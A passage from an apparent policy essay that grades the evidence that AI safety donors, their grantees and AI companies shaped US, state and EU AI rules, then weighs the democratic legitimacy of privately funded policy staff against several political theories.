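In the invented case, an early draft written by the fellow did most to persuade the investigator. Nobody seems to have published such a draft by a Horizon fellow for any real AI rule. The involvement of other people and groups with ties to safety donors is easier to trace. They include think tank researchers, a professor on loan to the White House and advocacy groups that put their names on bills.

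Evidence of influence is strong when a document or a participant's account connects funded staff or advisers to the text of a rule. It is partial when they had a relevant role but their contribution is unknown, and absent when their only connection was proximity to the rulemaking. The same test works for companies. Even strong evidence doesn't prove that the rule would have been different without their involvement, or that it was bad.

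It also matters whether people took part openly, as a bill's named sponsors do, or out of public view, as fellows usually do.

### The reporting threshold in Biden's executive order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models do harm. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

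Researchers at RAND helped write this part of the order. On 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed it, RAND's Jeff Alstott proposed six measures to a Senate subcommittee, one of them with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). In October, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action," the Washington Examiner reports. Politico then reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the threshold. Senator Ted Cruz summarised that article in a hostile letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. A RAND spokesperson described RAND's role as making initial recommendations for some provisions. He also said that RAND exists to share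 research with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Liberty Nation quotes an AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by recommending provisions rather than helping officials draft their own.

Cruz wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered much of the same ground, but on the measures that would have cost developers most it was a good deal milder:

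| What Alstott proposed | What the order required |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who is using them | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second; Commerce proposes identity checks for foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations keep them secure | Developers report what security they have |
| Independent assessors review models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report their own test results |
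| Gene synthesis companies check customers and screen all orders above a set length | Officials write a screening framework, which applies mainly through federal research grants |

The difference in the first row is larger than it looks. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them could perform about 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's threshold. Someone in government evidently decided against much of what Alstott wanted.

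There are other explanations for the parts that survived. Seven AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share safety information, so officials were already thinking about disclosure. Alstott had also worked on technology policy in the White House, and his former colleagues may have asked for his help because they agreed with him. The 10²⁶ figure is weak evidence because it is a round number a few times larger than any training run up to then, and two people could easily have picked it independently. But RAND accepts that it made early recommendations, so it is hard to doubt that it contributed something.

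President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and issued a replacement within his first week. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the change as a move away from Biden's focus on oversight. California and New York later put the order's 10²⁶ threshold into their own laws.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Benjamin Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, has the clearest link to both this policy and AI safety philanthropy. He ran a project on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Matheny, who had founded CSET and was then a White House official, brought him into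 government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Washington Examiner reported these details in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), using government records it had obtained.

The same records weaken the charge that a donor paid for a White House adviser. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university monthly, so taxpayers covered his time at the White House. Open Philanthropy had helped build the centre he came from, which is a less direct kind of influence.

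The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the controls. That is good evidence that he mattered, but it doesn't show which parts were his idea or whether the administration would have acted without him. Trump's first administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, and by 2022 politicians in both parties wanted to go further. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He also pointed out that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts.

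In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Cruz said there were reasonable concerns that such appointees were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders," and he named Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new administration to keep the controls. But when officials wrote the 2022 rule, Anthropic was a year old and had not yet released a product, which makes it less likely that the rule was meant to enrich its shareholders.

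Horizon's role is much harder to trace. In a profile, it credits a fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls," which could mean anything from drafting a bill to booking a witness.

In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a later, much broader export rule, issued in Biden's last days, that limited chip sales to most of the world. Restrictions on China remain, but the US government now considers exports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

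### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would have given American customers priority over foreign businesses in buying the best AI chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow. The office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act.

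The public evidence shows only that a funded staffer worked in the office. The office may not have replied because it had something to hide, or because its press secretary was busy. Banks is a China hawk who had been pressing Nvidia over its sales there, so he had his own reasons to write such a bill. An email or a dated draft could show whether the staffer had a role in it, but Congress is exempt from the freedom of information law used to obtain Buchanan's records.

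Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill that December, after Nvidia lobbied against it. Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, and by July it was in the Senate's next defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

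This time the companies seem to be losing. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip export bills to the defence package, including Banks's. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that Banks's measure would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That same week, members of both parties were questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China through another company. He said he hadn't known. That scandal explains the timing better than a fellowship does, and the bill still has to pass.

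### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would have let the state sue a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

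In California, an outside group that proposes a bill or helps to develop it can become its official sponsor, and the legislature's published analyses name the sponsors. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now called Encode AI. The first is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which received a large Open Philanthropy grant in 2022. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against a present harm, the use of algorithms in bail decisions.

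The evidence of influence is therefore strong, but it is the same kind that every lobby in Sacramento leaves. Companies knew who the sponsors were and attacked their motives as well as the bill. Wiener also had his own reasons to take an interest, since his San Francisco district is home to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The sponsors lost a good deal before the final vote. Wiener dropped a proposed state regulator for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had requested both changes. The legislature passed the weaker bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

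OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, so the veto was a success for them, though it is unclear whether they caused it. Newsom's reasons resembled some of their arguments, but several members of Congress and prominent academics had made similar ones. By the same test used for safety groups, this is partial evidence of industry influence.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener then expanded SB 53, a narrower bill he had introduced that January, to follow much of the group's advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

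Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored this bill, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was no longer a sponsor, so the connection to the largest safety donor is harder to trace. The sponsors clearly helped shape the law, but so did the governor's experts and Anthropic, which had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies.

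SB 53 requires much less than the law they first wanted. It has no compulsory audits, shutdown requirement or special liability for catastrophes. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.014% of the $7 billion in annual revenue Anthropic had around the time Newsom signed it. A company might still comply to avoid embarrassment.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

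The evidence that donors influenced the bill is partial at best. Safety groups, including Encode, campaigned openly for it, but the public record doesn't show how much of the text came from them. Horizon places its fellows in Washington, not Albany. Bores, a former engineer with a master's degree in computer science, also needed less help than most legislators.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of it with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban on releasing risky models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter deadline than California for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. Technology companies had lobbied for a weaker bill and mostly got one, though their allies spent heavily against Bores when he ran for Congress the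 following year.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," but leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the four working groups that drafted the code, and published their names. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to comment on the drafts.

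Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research group that has received Open Philanthropy grants, was a vice-chair of the group on how companies govern risk internally. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who often warns of catastrophe, chaired the one on technical safeguards. These experts drafted the text, which makes this the best documented case of a donor's grantee helping to write an AI rule. But Anderljung was one of several people who drafted his group's part, and the group's chair was Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament best known for criticizing the power of technology companies.

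One change to the code, the downgrading of discrimination, looks very much like what AI ethics researchers complain about. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final code of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers are to consider discrimination only where relevant.

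Safety-minded experts may have pushed discrimination off the code's list, but companies also wanted a shorter list, and they met the chairs in separate workshops that most other participants did not attend. The AI Act also covers discrimination elsewhere, in its rules on systems that companies use for hiring or lending. The Commission published successive drafts but no record of who argued for each change, so outsiders know who wrote the code but not whose arguments led to the changes.

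Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. All five companies must still obey the Act.

### The campaign to override state laws

Much of the AI industry wants a single set of national rules instead of many state ones. In March 2025, OpenAI publicly asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Two months later, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into their budget bill. This is the same sort of evidence as Alstott's testimony and Biden's order, because in both cases a request was followed by a similar provision that other people also wanted.

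Senators voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposed ban on state enforcement of AI laws. Republican lawmakers were circulating new language by November (Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but an attempt to attach the ban to the defence bill also failed, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Safety groups opposed the ban, but so did 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors, so the groups were not solely responsible for its defeat.

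President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband money. In March the administration proposed a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the dispute, which no court had settled by the end of November.

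The order gave the president's AI adviser, then the venture capitalist David Sacks, the job of helping to draft a law that would override state laws. This is firmer evidence than anyone has produced about a Horizon fellow, because the order assigns the work to a named office. Sacks had public authority for the work, but he came from an industry that stood to gain from it. He now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, which has only one scientist, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026).

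Sacks had left his White House post by May 2026, when he and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played a key part in persuading Trump not to sign an order on AI (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Few safety donors could hope to have that much influence over the president.

The industry had another success that month in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems, and both xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies largely on giving people notice. EPIC says it drops "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had voiced doubts about the original law on the day he signed it. The state AI law that has suffered the clearest defeat therefore dealt with present harms, and safety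 donors had no obvious role in it.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, which is evidence against the claim that privately funded staff took control of AI policy in 2023.

The fellows did have opportunities to influence AI rules. An Open Philanthropy web page said they would be involved in "drafting legislation," and photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* quotes both details from Politico. The same article describes an April 2023 email in which Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.

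Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework they published that September. Alstott's plan came first and may have influenced them, but Sam Altman had also publicly called for licensing before the framework appeared, at Blumenthal's hearing in May. Congress did not enact licensing. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that three years later the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

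Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress was still far from agreement that month because Trump opposed regulation. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Open lobbying, or possibly just an election, seems to have shaped one bill. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed blocking state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that their draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act with Trahan's support. It would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance's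 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)), and barred states from adding requirements for developers in those areas.

In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), safety groups and others asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The signatories came from both of the camps that supposedly compete for attention. They included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, which had helped to hold the 2023 briefing on AI and civil rights.

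Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which she explained on 19 November, would let stronger state laws stand. That matches the letter's third request. But her party had won control of Congress two weeks earlier and no longer needed to give up state laws to win Republican votes, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. The bill also lacks binding federal safety standards, the groups' first request.

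Two newer proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government testers inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to come into effect. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

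Not all of the drafting favours safety donors. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, describes proposed terms for the private evaluators that some bills would license. One of these terms would exclude any organisation that takes money from funders linked to AI labs, which might rule out every Coefficient Giving grantee because Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic. The post relies on private conversations, and its author could not share a draft. If it is accurate, someone involved in drafting federal AI legislation regards safety philanthropy as a conflict of interest.

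The same post also gives critics some support. It tells people who work on AI safety that congressional staff sometimes write bills themselves, and suggests the Horizon fellowship as a way to get such a job. Horizon didn't write that advice, but some of its applicants may already hope to change the law when they apply.

The executive branch has moved closer to what safety groups want, even though President Trump calls their warnings a hoax. One of his orders keeps AI rules voluntary but sets up classified government assessments of models' hacking abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Hashim and colleagues say the administration now in effect requires approval before a release, and that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Safety groups had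 asked for audits for years. But the government changed course after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and those break-ins probably influenced the decision more than any policy memo did.

### Grading the evidence

The grades below rate the evidence that the people named shaped each rule or decision.

| Rule or decision | Who | Their role | Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
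| Reporting threshold, 2023 executive order | RAND researchers | Outside advisers | Strong | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Chip export controls, 2022 | Buchanan, from CSET | Official on loan | Partial | Partly in force |
| GAIN AI Act | A Horizon fellow | Placed staff | Absent | Left out of the final defence bill |
| Federal licensing plan, 2023 | Alstott | Private proposal to staff | Partial | Never passed |
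| California's SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other groups | Open sponsors | Strong | Weakened, then vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | Encode and two other groups | Open sponsors | Strong | In force, milder than SB 1047 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Encode and other safety groups | Open campaigners | Partial | Signed after heavy cuts |
| EU code of practice | Anderljung and other named experts | Appointed drafters | Strong | Published; signing is voluntary |
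| Veto of SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Open opponents | Partial | Veto stood |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI and other companies | Open lobbying | Partial | Failed twice in Congress |
| Order against state AI laws, 2025 | Sacks | Presidential adviser | Strong | In force, with no court ruling yet |
| Colorado's rewritten AI Act | xAI | Lawsuit | Partial | Weaker law replaced the original |
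| Unsigned AI order, May 2026 | Sacks and Zuckerberg | Direct appeal to Trump | Strong | Trump did not sign |

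## What democratic legitimacy asks of funders and placed staff

RAND researchers helped write the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, and advocacy groups openly sponsored California's bills. That doesn't settle whether they should have had this influence, because a donor-paid adviser may improve a law without having had the right to shape it. Political philosophers have several theories of donors' power over public decisions, but these mostly concern schools, health and welfare, so they need some adapting before they apply to a fellow in a Senate office.

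People can easily bend such theories to suit their politics. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich wonders whether Diane Ravitch, who had criticised the Gates Foundation and others for pushing changes in public schools, would have celebrated if they had pushed the reforms she preferred. Los Angeles Review of Books' *State-Sponsored Empire Building* applies the complaint about unaccountable donors to the Koch family's gifts to right-wing charities.

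One way to test a principle about placements is to imagine an oil company, a civil-rights foundation or an AI lab paying for the same post on the same terms. Anyone who would accept one of these funders but not another should be able to say which difference between them matters. A funder's financial stake in the legislation could justify treating it differently, but liking its cause could not.

### Power that voters cannot remove

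In his Stanford Social Innovation Review summary of his book *Just Giving*, Reich treats large-scale giving as a form of power, because a foundation that spends private money on a public purpose changes the lives of people who cannot vote its trustees out or take their business elsewhere. Taxpayers also pay part of the cost. At the 39% top rate of 2017, a $1,000 gift cost a rich donor only $610, because it cut the donor's tax by $390. On the same terms, the public would bear $58,500 of a $150,000 fellowship that it had no part in choosing.

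Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations, because their lack of accountability can be useful. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need profits, while a foundation can pay for an experiment that may fail or take decades. If it works, government can take it over. Reich describes such a project as auditioning for public money. Between 1911 and 1917, Andrew Carnegie's money helped create more than 1,500 public libraries, on condition that towns contributed too, usually 10% of the grant each year. The programme ended soon afterwards, and the towns paid for the libraries themselves.

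On this view, a fellowship programme is an experiment in whether Congress works better with AI specialists. It needs to be evaluated honestly, and it needs to end when Congress starts paying for the specialists itself or the idea has failed. Horizon's programme can still fairly be called an experiment, since its first fellows started in 2022. The AAAS programme is hard to call one, because it has been sending scientists to Congress since 1973.

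Unlike a library, which could not influence the town's decision about whether to pay for it, a fellow also advises the people who decide whether to adopt the fellow's ideas. Reich accepts foundation-backed policies that "win the approval of citizens and public officials," but an official's approval means less if the same foundation paid for the official's adviser.

Reich worries little about the size of foundations, because the $3 billion the Gates Foundation gave each year was small compared with the $600 billion the United States spent on schools. That comparison doesn't apply to AI in Congress, where even a small programme can supply a large share of the specialists.

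The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings asked why rich people should be the ones to run the experiments. She suggested that juries or a lottery award public grants to citizens with ideas. Reich replied that public funders already do something similar and that politicians interfere with them. He has a point in the case of AI, since the government's own testing centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

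A civil-rights foundation could use Reich's defence as easily as a safety foundation could. An oil company or an AI lab would find it harder to use, because each profits from one result of the experiment and would have reason to hide the other. A safety foundation that owns shares in Anthropic has some of the same difficulty.

### Deciding what is good for other people

Saunders-Hastings's *Private Virtues, Public Vices* argues that democracy is valuable because it lets people live as equals. Donors can undermine that equality by taking control of matters that concern everyone, or by treating the people they help as poor judges of their own good.

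The second of these, paternalism, does not require force. In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich imagine wealthy parents who set up a trust for their adult children. It pays out at 18, 30 and 45, with conditions at each stage. The children don't need the money, freely accept the terms and end up better off, but the conditions still express the parents' distrust of their judgement.

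A Gates Foundation programme against HIV/AIDS began in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but deaths in pregnancy and childhood had risen. Critics complained that the programme had excluded elected officials from its decisions, and feared that its higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care. A well-paid fellowship could similarly draw an able computer scientist away from studying, say, errors in benefits systems. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

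How paternalistic a placement is depends largely on its terms. A donor who pays for whichever specialist an office wants trusts the office's judgment. A donor who pays only for experts on catastrophe, believing that members of Congress worry about the wrong things, is more paternalistic. The office can refuse the gift, but the citizens who will live under the resulting law have no such choice. Saunders-Hastings (2019), in *Benevolent giving and the problem of paternalism*, argues that donors threaten respect when they act as if entitled to pursue their own idea of the good to the full, a warning that effective altruists may find uncomfortable.

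One objection is that if it is paternalistic to think Congress has missed something, then everyone who petitions it is paternalistic. Saunders-Hastings and Reich would look at whose judgement prevails over time. An office can ignore a petition, whereas a fellow who is its only AI specialist may settle dozens of questions in a year. Saunders-Hastings and Reich wouldn't ban such gifts, though. They say it would have been outrageous for the US government to block aid that Botswana's elected officials had accepted, and they would rather strengthen the recipient's bargaining position.

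A fellow funded by an oil company would be less insulting to the public than one funded by a philanthropist, because oil companies don't usually claim to know what is best for the public. Most people would still trust the philanthropist's fellow more, since they would expect less biased advice. A rule on privately funded staff therefore needs to address both the insult and the risk of bias.

### Decisions that belong to all citizens

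Saunders-Hastings would let the public decide case by case what counts as a matter of common concern. *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, by the philosopher Ted Lechterman (2022), summarises a book that draws a firmer line. Donations are welcome for art, sport, religion and independent civic groups, where citizens want different things. But citizens should jointly control and pay for the goods that their equal standing depends on, such as basic education and policing. Private help with these goods should be temporary and aim to leave government able to provide them itself.

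Lawmaking surely falls on the public side of that line, since it sets the rules for everything else. Lechterman's principle therefore implies that taxpayers should pay for a senator's AI adviser, and that a donor may do so only as a stopgap. A think tank fellow is different, because Lechterman values private money for keeping critics of government independent. A Horizon fellow who spends one year at Brookings and the next in the Senate would move from an acceptable post to a doubtful one, though the work might change little.

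He would limit donors' power even over think tanks. Every citizen would receive an equal voucher to give to a nonprofit, and anyone who wanted to give more would have to buy extra vouchers at rising prices. If each voucher were worth $50, paying for 35 fellows, which a single donor can do now, would take the support of 100,000 people.

Lechterman's theory distinguishes least between funders. Under it, a Senate post funded by a civil-rights foundation would be illegitimate for the same reason as one funded by an oil company. This should trouble some of Horizon's critics, because the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation has long placed fellows in congressional offices.

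Saunders-Hastings doubts that excluding donors gives citizens much more control when institutions respond poorly to the public. If every Horizon fellow left government, officials might rely more on company lobbyists to explain AI. Lechterman grants that donors can take on democratic duties when they stand in for government, such as giving the people affected some input and oversight, but he insists that the arrangement should not become permanent.

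### Acting in the public's name

Officials make many choices that the law leaves open. In *The Privatized State*, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that such a choice is legitimate only if the official has valid authority, acts for public reasons and stays within the mandate. Otherwise, she argues, the official is imposing a private will on everyone else. The law professor Alexander Volokh sets out her argument in detail and then rejects it in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026).

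Cordelli's main example is WorkOpts, a company hired by states to help people on welfare. Its contract required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10% of them in jobs, and its parent company wanted an 8% profit. WorkOpts met the contract's terms but drastically cut the time caseworkers spent with each person. She concludes that its managers were not truly acting for the government, because they interpreted their public duties in light of a private goal.

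A fellow could do something similar without breaking any instruction. Suppose an agency asks a fellow to assess the risks of a new model. If the fellow's teachers, friends and next employer all fear catastrophe, the fellow may take "risks" to mean the risk of catastrophe. Cordelli's theory applies most directly to posts like those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where TechCongress fellows have led teams. It fits a Senate office less well, because a senator's aides serve her political goals and don't owe the public impartiality.

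She also warns that the effects of such arrangements accumulate. A government that hands over a task loses the skill to do it, then the skill to supervise whoever does it, and so hands over more. One donor-paid fellow among ten publicly paid AI specialists would do little harm, but if ten such fellows were the only AI specialists in Congress, nobody else there could check their work.

Volokh answers that government can write public duties into the contract. An office could require a fellow to follow the same ethics rules as its other staff, disclose outside ties and be loyal only to the office. He adds that public servants have private motives too, including a wish to relax at work. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, similarly argues that policymaking by public officials faces much the same challenge to its legitimacy as policymaking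 by private actors.

These replies show that a private salary alone doesn't make a post illegitimate. But if a good contract is enough to make a Horizon fellow legitimate, it is also enough for a fellow paid by an oil company. Many people would still object to the oil company's fellow even with a flawless contract, which suggests they care about something no contract can control, such as which problems a person notices first.

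### Depending on the wrong people

Lawful influence can also leave an institution unable to serve its purpose. In *Republic, Lost* (2011), the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that the framers of the Constitution wanted Congress to depend on the people alone, but members now also depend on the people who pay for their campaigns. They can drift towards those funders' views without taking a bribe or even noticing.

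An office that cannot handle an AI bill without a free fellow depends on whoever supplies the fellow. The dependence is fairly weak, though, because a fellow costs little and leaves after a year or two. A member might lose an aide for annoying a fellowship's donors, which is a much smaller threat than losing the seat for annoying a super PAC. Lessig's argument therefore counts far more heavily against the election money on both sides than against placements.

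The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) describes a related view, that people are less at a donor's mercy if they can choose among several donors. An office that can get staff from Horizon, TechCongress or the AAAS is in a better position than one with a single source, as long as the same donor doesn't fund all three.

The election-law scholar Richard Hasen has objected that Lessig's complaint about dependence is really about inequality. Congress also depends on parties, reporters and outside experts, and nobody thinks all of that dependence is corrupt. If the problem is unequal influence, it applies to a fellow funded by a civil-rights foundation as well as one funded by an AI lab, although the lab's fellow also raises the worry that the lab wants something for itself.

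### Whether final say, expertise or parity is enough

Horizon's defenders say that the host office directs the work, and elected officials do keep the vote. The philosopher Niko Kolodny's work gives this defence a theoretical basis. He argues that if citizens have equal influence over political decisions, and those decisions can overrule private ones, then private power is less threatening because equals ultimately control it. Saunders-Hastings and Reich answer that real political systems fall short of that equality. A simpler problem is that the argument assumes politics can check private power from outside, as when politicians regulate a museum that a donor has built. A fellow works on the political decisions themselves, so those decisions cannot be an independent check on the fellow.

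Suppose there are eight ways to regulate an AI model and a privately funded fellow's memo to a senator lists three. The senator chooses freely among those three, and voters can hold her accountable only for that choice, because neither she nor they ever saw the other five. An oil company could equally say that the senator has the final vote on drilling rules drafted by a fellow it funds, and few people would find that reassuring. Her final vote does justify holding her responsible for her bill, whoever wrote the memo.

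Expertise is a better defence on questions that have a right answer. An estimate of training computation is correct or incorrect whoever paid for it, so an office should check the calculation rather than dismiss it because of who pays the fellow. How much risk to accept is a different kind of question. A petroleum engineer on an oil company's payroll may be right about the wells, but a senator shouldn't let him decide how much pollution is tolerable. But memos on AI often mix the two kinds of question, sometimes in one sentence.

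The next defence is that other interests do the same, since technology companies pay for lobbyists and have helped to pay for fellows. This is a good reason to apply the same rules to companies and safety donors, and a good answer to anyone who would ban only the donors. But it doesn't show that either practice is legitimate. An oil company could defend its own funding in the same way, by pointing to environmental foundations.

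Parity between two rich groups also does nothing for everyone else. If AI companies paid for 50 fellows and safety donors for 35, the donors could match them by adding 15, but tenants who worry about software that screens renters would still have none. Spreading the cost among more donors doesn't fully solve this. Saunders-Hastings calls giving circles, in which middle-class donors pool their money and jointly choose causes, "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies, because people outside the circle still have no vote.

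### Speaking for future people

Safety donors can argue, as most interests cannot, that they speak for people who are not yet born. Those people cannot vote, lobby or give money, though a catastrophe could prevent them from ever living. Politicians think about the next election, and Reich's case for foundations rests partly on their ability to look further ahead. These are good reasons for someone to raise the interests of future people in Congress.

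An argument that someone should speak for future people doesn't show who should do so, or how much weight the claim should carry. The people a civil-rights foundation speaks for will object if it misrepresents them, but future people can't correct anyone. An oil company could say that future people will need the wealth that cheap energy creates. An AI lab could say that they will need the cures that faster progress brings, and a safety foundation could say that they will need the lab to slow down.

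Estimates of future lives saved do little to constrain policy arguments. If 10 trillion people might one day live, a policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 10 million lives on average, which would outweigh almost any present harm. A cut of one in a trillion saves ten. Nobody can tell which figure is right for a particular clause in a bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this uncertainty among the objections to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority. Some critics also think people owe more to those alive now and in the near future.

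Many safety advocates expect the danger within decades or sooner, in which case it threatens people who can already vote. The advocates can make most of their argument to those voters directly and don't need a special right to speak for anyone else.

### Duties of each party

The lists below label a duty "agreed" if it follows from all five theories (those of Reich, Saunders-Hastings, Lechterman, Cordelli and Lessig) and "disputed" if it follows from only some of them.

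Funders:

- Agreed: publish every grant for placements, its conditions and any financial stake in the companies affected.
- Agreed: stay out of decisions about who goes where and what they work on, through a firewall or some other arrangement.
- Disputed: set a date for the funding to end. Reich's and Lechterman's arguments call for one, while Saunders-Hastings cares more about who has control than about how long it lasts.
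- Disputed: give people whom the policies will affect a say in the programme. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue for this together, but Reich's own case for experiments depends on protecting funders from some kinds of pressure.
- Disputed: sell shares in AI companies. Lessig's concern about dependence points that way, but disclosure might satisfy the others.

Intermediaries:

- Agreed: publish how they choose fellows, and enough about applicants for outsiders to check whether the selection leans one way.
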